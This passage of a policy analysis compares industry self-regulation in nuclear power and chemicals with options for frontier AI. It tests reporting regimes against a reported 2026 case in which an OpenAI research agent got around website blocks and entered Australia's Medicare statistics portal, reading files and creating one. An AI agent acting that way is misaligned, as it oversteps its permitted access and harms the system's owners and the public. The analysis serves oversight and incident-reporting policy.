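Each company would still gain more by receiving jailbreak warnings without sharing its own, 10 instead of 6. But the other five could then stop warning it, so it would gain an extra 4 once and lose 6 every time the others shared. That gives each company good reason to cooperate, and the companies can sustain this arrangement by themselves.

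The companies can't do the same with incidents. A company that the others excluded from a reporting agreement would save 12 and lose only 5, so it would benefit from being excluded. Even if all six kept their promises, each would be 7 worse off than if nobody reported. Without reporting, society would lose a gain of 23 per report, but almost all of that benefit would go to people outside the group.

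A penalty can change this. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident and *F* the penalty for hiding it. A company acting alone will report if the expected penalty is greater than the cost of reporting:

$$pF > 12$$

The penalty must exceed 24 if the chance of discovery is 50%, and 120 if the chance is 10%. Better detection can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, which is useful when the law caps fines.

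SAFA could try to impose the penalty itself by also expelling companies from the jailbreak exchange for hiding incidents. An expelled company would lose 6 each time the others shared, so at a 50% chance of discovery, the threat of expulsion would deter a company from hiding incidents if it expected more than four further rounds. But the companies would have to adopt that rule first, and they would prefer to share only jailbreaks. If each had one jailbreak and one incident to disclose, each would end up with 6 − 7 = −1 under the rule and 6 without it.

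Confidentiality makes a private arrangement more attractive to companies. Suppose guaranteeing secrecy reduced the cost of reporting an incident from 12 to 4. If all six companies reported, each would gain 5 − 4 = 1, so they might agree to report without a law requiring it. But if secrecy also kept the public from learning anything useful, the gain to society from each report would fall from 23 to 1. A confidential report to an official who could warn the victims would preserve much more of the benefit.

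The example leaves out a company's reputation, which can suffer when a rival hides a disaster and the public blames the whole industry. It also assumes that companies know about their own incidents. Unless the law also required monitoring, a heavy penalty for hiding incidents could tempt a company to monitor its agents less so that it had nothing to report. Real companies differ in size and caution, and some employees will report a danger because they think it is right. Nobody knows the real costs and benefits, so a legislator can't use the figures to decide how large a fine should be.

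### Nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that an industry can police itself well. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, but it also called for strict standards from a government regulator. The utilities created INPO two months later.

*Changing Business as Usual* describes inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in about 2010, when 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. One third were permanent inspectors, one third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing their report. They watched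 staff at work and in simulator exercises instead of checking the plant against a list of rules.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of sites received a 1, and no site had received a 5, which triggered a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

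Low grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, charges lower premiums to sites with better ratings. The insurer required each owner to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever tried to show that it did. Leaving INPO would therefore have put a utility's insurance at risk. Today the insurer also receives copies of INPO's evaluation reports.

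Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much INPO relied on the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

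If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules, it must tell the member to report the violation and make sure the NRC finds out if the member doesn't. The same rule would be useful for SAFA, because companies could discuss ordinary weaknesses in confidence but couldn't use SAFA to hide something they had a legal duty to report.

American nuclear plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and workers' exposure to radiation has fallen a lot. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility that has a plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

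Camacho also describes a new threat to this system. Dozens of startups want to build novel reactors, and several are reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Others said they might join later, and most were years away from producing electricity. The NRC was also planning to reduce its inspections of power plants, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture was strong. If both trends continue, the government will be relying on a private system that some of the riskiest newcomers have not joined.

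### The chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry fell. The American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association results signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check them, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

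King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the EPA's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type of production, so that members could be compared fairly with non-members that made similar products.

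The companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies changed their membership during the period, so this test had little power to detect a difference. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

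They suggested that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making it harder for environmental groups and journalists to tell careful companies from careless ones once both could display the same commitment. Among other possible explanations, members might have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. Pollution from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, but the programme doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

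Economists later studied 3,278 plants over the period from 1988 to 2001 and tried harder to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins. They relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, since the programme could not have influenced that choice. They estimated that plants owned by participating companies released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. This is a large difference, given that the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

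In *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study, Cunningham (1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry. *Changing Business as Usual* is more favourable to the programme, and cites research showing that executives from leading companies put pressure on others at industry meetings. The two findings are compatible, because executives may well have persuaded some laggards to adopt the codes without persuading them to pollute less.

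The industry eventually changed the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King notes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. They could do that research only because the law had forced companies to publish their emissions since 1987. Without those records, the industry's own annual assessments would have been the main evidence of whether the programme worked.

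### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

King finds that effective programmes usually have outside pressure, impartial checks on members and a forum for revising the rules. Frontier AI companies already have a forum, since the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord both bring them together regularly. The table compares the conditions that are harder to meet.

| Condition | Nuclear power | US chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
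|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 26 utilities in about 2010 | About 1,500 companies | A handful at the frontier, with others close behind |
| Limited competition | Yes, in INPO's early decades | No | No, the leaders are racing |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Probably strong after a disaster |
| Inspection by outsiders | Every two years | Not required | Some tests and assessments, with auditors due by 31 December |
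| Regulator that can act on the findings | NRC can close a plant | None enforced the codes | Yes in the EU; weak in the United States |
| Membership in practice compulsory | Yes, for existing utilities | No | No |

The small number of companies is the main advantage. Six chief executives can know each other's records and easily notice when one is absent. The Deepwater Horizon commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gave several reasons why it would not transfer easily: the oil industry was fragmented, cooperation between executives raised antitrust concerns, and companies worried about exposing proprietary information. Frontier AI shares only the last two problems, but both are severe.

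AI differs from nuclear power most in how much its companies compete. When INPO began, a utility could generally help a plant in another state without losing customers to it. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI overtake it. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other members would therefore be hard to copy, and professional auditors who don't work for a rival would suit AI better.

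The race also affects which dangers companies work on. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that developers will fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because customers notice them. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, and a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. An industry body that relied on its members' commercial interests would probably do well on the faults that customers see and much worse on preventing rare catastrophes.

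The threat of regulation has grown now that Democrats are about to take over Congress and California has sued OpenAI. But the threat works only while companies believe it. INPO's members faced a regulator with permanent powers, which they knew would still exist after the next election.

INPO also has far more resources than the Forum. Its annual budget is about $110 million, more than 35 times the Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year, and it has about 375 staff, including people on loan. Frontier developers could easily afford a body of that size. If SAFA's budget were close to the Forum's, that would suggest its founders did not intend it to inspect anyone very closely.

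Frontier AI today involves only a few companies, and a similarly small membership helped private coordination work in nuclear power. But its enforcement looks more like that of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Private coordination should therefore work reasonably well for sharing jailbreaks and agreeing on tests, but it is much less likely to get companies to report their own incidents.

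### Private standards and licensed auditors under public control

Governments can use the industry's expertise without leaving enforcement to it. A private body can write detailed rules that a public agency must approve, as FINRA does for brokers. Or the two can divide the work, as in the nuclear industry, where the NRC enforces legal minimums and INPO asks for more. For AI, a law could require companies to report incidents, keep logs and admit inspectors, while SAFA worked out how to test new models for deception and revised the method every few months. Companies could not opt out of the basic duties, because those would be set by law.

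OpenAI's blueprint combines public and private oversight. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks. CAISI would certify private assessors to periodically examine a company's security, its monitoring, its most capable internal models and its progress towards self-improving AI. Unlike the auditors under the White House accord, these assessors would report their findings to CAISI.

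CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not block them. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects developers from delays if CAISI is understaffed, but gives them little reason to support a larger budget for it. Amodei's proposed agency could block a release, which would be safer if its staff were competent but would otherwise slow releases down.

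OpenAI also wants Congress to give developers legal certainty when they share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents. This would help exchanges that companies already have good reasons to join. OpenAI's proposal on mandatory incident reporting is weaker, because it covers only incidents "involving deployed models" and so would miss break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI wrote the blueprint before either break-in and asked California in August for a stronger law, so it may have changed its mind. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, including California's, which covers at least some incidents with internal models.

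Certified auditors could perform some technical checks that companies can't credibly perform on themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines ways of governing AI models while they run, and finds that some of these methods need a trusted outside verifier. For instance, a company can sign a statement that it ran a particular model with a particular safeguard, but the signature means little if only the company vouches for it. *Beyond Training* accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could solve this problem, even if the industry set them up.

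Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark describe "regulatory markets", in which the government would license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Competition between these regulators could produce better methods, but also more lenient ones, because a licensed regulator would still want to please its clients. The government could reduce that risk by assigning regulators to companies, paying them from a levy on developers, and withdrawing the licence of any regulator that missed an obvious danger.

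Insurers have a stronger reason to be strict, because they pay for some of the damage. Trout wants the law to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer that covers them all. The richest companies could then no longer choose to go without insurance. Trout would also bar a company from using an insurer it owned alone, since it would then be checking its own work. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which could benefit from such a requirement. The plan also depends on pricing disasters that have never happened, although a mutual owned by the developers would at least give each one a financial reason to inspect the others.

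Public oversight has to be more than nominal. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to foresee what a fall in house prices would do to them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". An agency that licensed AI auditors would need enough skilled staff to repeat some of the auditors' tests on the models, and the power to act when its results differed from theirs.

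## How the arrangements compare on one incident

An agency can check a company's tests only if it knows what to look for, and it can punish a failure only if it learns of it. This section uses the June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal to compare how much officials would have learned under each arrangement. Some of the arrangements did not exist then and others were not fully in force, so the comparison assumes that all of them were in full force, that OpenAI had joined every voluntary one, and that its agent ran on a model large enough to be covered by the laws that set computing-power thresholds.

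The breach is a good test because it was a serious warning but did little damage. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The data the agent reached was aggregated and is now public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

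The table shows when a report would have been due if the breach had been reportable. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest, so the deadlines run from that date. OpenAI's email reached Australia on 10 September.

| Arrangement | Covered? | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's agreement | Only what the agent was able to do, not the break-in | The other five members | None published | None published | No outsider |
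| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | No, they concern the testing of models | American or British testers, if OpenAI chose to tell them | None for incidents | None | Testers, for the models they receive |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | AI Office | 5 days (17 August) | None if not covered; otherwise a fine under the AI Act | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days (27 August) | None here; up to $1 million for a reportable incident | Attorney General, with no right to test models |
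| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours (15 August) | None if not covered; otherwise up to $1 million for a first violation | The new office |
| White House accord | Yes, as a broken promise | OpenAI's own directors | None | None | An auditor OpenAI hires |
| Australia's planned law | Probably | Australian government | "Rapid", with no period set | "Significant", with no amount set | A new regulator and the AI Safety Institute |

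### California and New York

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach was none of them. No one stole a model's weights, no one died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its own developer. The agent got around blocks on websites, but there is no public sign that it misled OpenAI.

A far worse breach might not have counted either. If the agent had copied the medical history of every patient in Australia, nobody would have suffered a physical injury, and OpenAI could have argued that copying records does not damage property. OpenAI would have owed California no report even if the agent had broken into a health agency in Sacramento instead.

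Cal OES might have learned something indirectly from OpenAI's regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But a company can describe a general risk without naming the portal where it saw the problem.

New York took most of its text from SB 53, so its law would probably have missed the breach too. A 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if the law's definition doesn't cover the incident. But New York's new office could try to add break-ins at other organisations to the definition by rule, without a new statute.

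### The EU Code of Practice

The Code comes closer, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. The agent plainly breached the government server's security when it made the server carry out its instructions. It is less clear whether the breach was "serious", since the agent saw only aggregated figures and apparently disrupted nothing.

OpenAI could also have argued that the Code did not apply, because the affected server was outside the EU and no European customer could use the agent. The Commission would have had a stronger case if the agent had entered a French or German health portal instead.

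OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, so it would probably not have filed one about Medicare. If it had reported within the Code's five-day deadline, the AI Office would have known 24 days before Services Australia received the email. The Commission could then have warned the Australian government if the two had a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but it would have had no duty to.

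### The voluntary arrangements

The White House accord describes what went wrong better than the American state laws do. Its signatories promised to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and the agent did both. OpenAI's internal team should have caught it, or an outside auditor might later have found it in the logs. Either would have reported to OpenAI's directors. The directors could then have kept quiet without breaking the accord's reporting terms, none of which involve a government or a victim.

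Under the Forum's agreement, OpenAI could have warned its competitors about the agent but not, strictly speaking, about the portal, because a security flaw in a government website is neither a flaw in an AI model nor an attempt to get into one. The Forum's capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and autonomy, so OpenAI could have described what the agent had managed to do. Other developers whose agents had also entered outside systems could then have searched their own logs for the same behaviour.

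The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI would have helped least with this event. If OpenAI had submitted the internal agent, testers might have discovered that it could break into a server, but not that it had already done so.

### Australia's planned law

The Australian government was already proposing to require companies to report "rogue" incidents on 18 September, several days before the Prime Minister disclosed the breach to the public (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). By November the proposal had grown to six duties, including one to inform the government of cybersecurity incidents (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

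Read literally, that duty covers the Medicare breach, because it sets no minimum amount of harm. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the law would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and would require security controls at every stage of development and deployment. A company that sells a chatbot to Australians might therefore also have to report what its unreleased agents do. But the law has only been announced, and its drafters could narrow it.

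Australia's Parliament could easily make the law too narrow. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor" while announcing the law. If Parliament copied the European list of serious harms or California's $1 billion threshold, the law could miss the incident that the government used to justify it.

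The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed how the government had handled the breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of AI safety problems, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Such a requirement would clearly cover the breach, because it would depend on what the model did and not on how much damage followed.

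The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits it to fairly little. EconoTimes notes that the review's proposals are separate from the six duties. The duties already include incident reporting, but the government has not yet said whether companies must report model misbehavior that breaches no one's security.

It has not fixed a deadline or a penalty either. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. Such an offence would give OpenAI a reason to monitor its agents, because a company that never checked for harmful conduct would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. It could also make lawyers nervous about reporting, since the report might become evidence for the prosecution. The review's other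 idea, criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the regulations, would address failure to report more directly if the regulations required reporting.

Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted over the Medicare breach itself. When a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

### Who decides what counts

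Under the voluntary arrangements, companies write the terms or agree on them with an agency. In Europe, California and New York, legislatures wrote the definitions, but the company still applies them first, and officials normally see only the cases it thinks qualify. A company can therefore interpret "serious" narrowly for months before anyone disagrees.

Companies also want a say in the wording, as the Frontier Model Forum made clear in May. An OpenAI spokesperson told Australian journalists that the company would work with the government on its legislation. OpenAI's advice would be valuable, but letting the company choose the threshold would be unwise, because it first judged that it did not need to tell anyone about the German wiki.

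One way to limit this discretion would be to make companies keep a short record of every incident they decided not to report, with their reasons, and let the regulator read it. An official who found the Medicare breach in that record could disagree with OpenAI's decision. Officials in California can't do that now if they don't know OpenAI has made the decision.

### Whether the warning reaches the country harmed

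Only Australia's planned law would require anyone to tell Australia about the incident. Under each of the other arrangements, the news would have gone to a competitor, a director or an official in another government, who could have chosen whether to pass it on.

Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government passes its own law, a company whose agent accessed servers in 20 countries could have to file 20 reports on different forms. Large developers can handle that, but the greater problem is that some countries have no such law, or have too small a market to make a developer obey one.

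A rule in the developer's home jurisdiction would protect them better. California has far more power over OpenAI than Australia does. It could require developers to tell the owner of any system their models enter without permission, and the owner's government, wherever the system is, but SB 53 does not require this.

### Whether anyone could have noticed the silence

An outsider without OpenAI's logs would have had little chance of finding the breach from the company's side. Among public bodies, the AI Office comes closest to having the necessary access, because it can demand documents and appoint experts. It would still have needed to ask about agents entering outside systems, and OpenAI could have disputed its right to ask about an internal model.

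The accord's auditor might have been better placed, since someone inside the company could read the logs without first suspecting a particular incident. But the auditor works for OpenAI and reports to its board. Illinois's audit law is a start on solving this, and a legislature could go further by requiring auditors to tell a regulator about any unreported break-in they find.

Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently. That is a sensible way to learn what a model might do next, but it would not show what an earlier version did in June. To find that out, the new regulator will need access to the developer's records, and the government has not yet said whether the regulator will have that access.

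The victim might also notice an incident, but Services Australia evidently did not, as its staff didn't confirm that the flaw was real until five days after OpenAI's email. As the invented example with six companies showed, penalties for hiding an incident work only if discovery is reasonably likely, and in this case it seems to have been unlikely.

### Whether the recipient could act

OpenAI could stop the agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. Other developers could look for the same behaviour in their models, and other governments could search their systems for traces. A single report to Cal OES or the AI Office would have led to none of this unless the officials there knew whom to call. A report on California's form does not have to name the system that the model entered, so officials at Cal OES might not have known whose system it was.

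According to Information Age, OpenAI sent its warning to the right organisation, Services Australia, but to an inbox that staff checked once a day, even though the agency's cyber security operations centre works around the clock. PM&C found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose incident procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed for an AI agent that broke in while doing research. Staff were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government did not consider the wider consequences early.

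The review recommends faster exchanges between technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and suggests seconding officials to AI companies. Secondments could help officials and OpenAI's staff know whom to call in each other's organisations. But the government will also need people who can judge what they are told. In response to the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.
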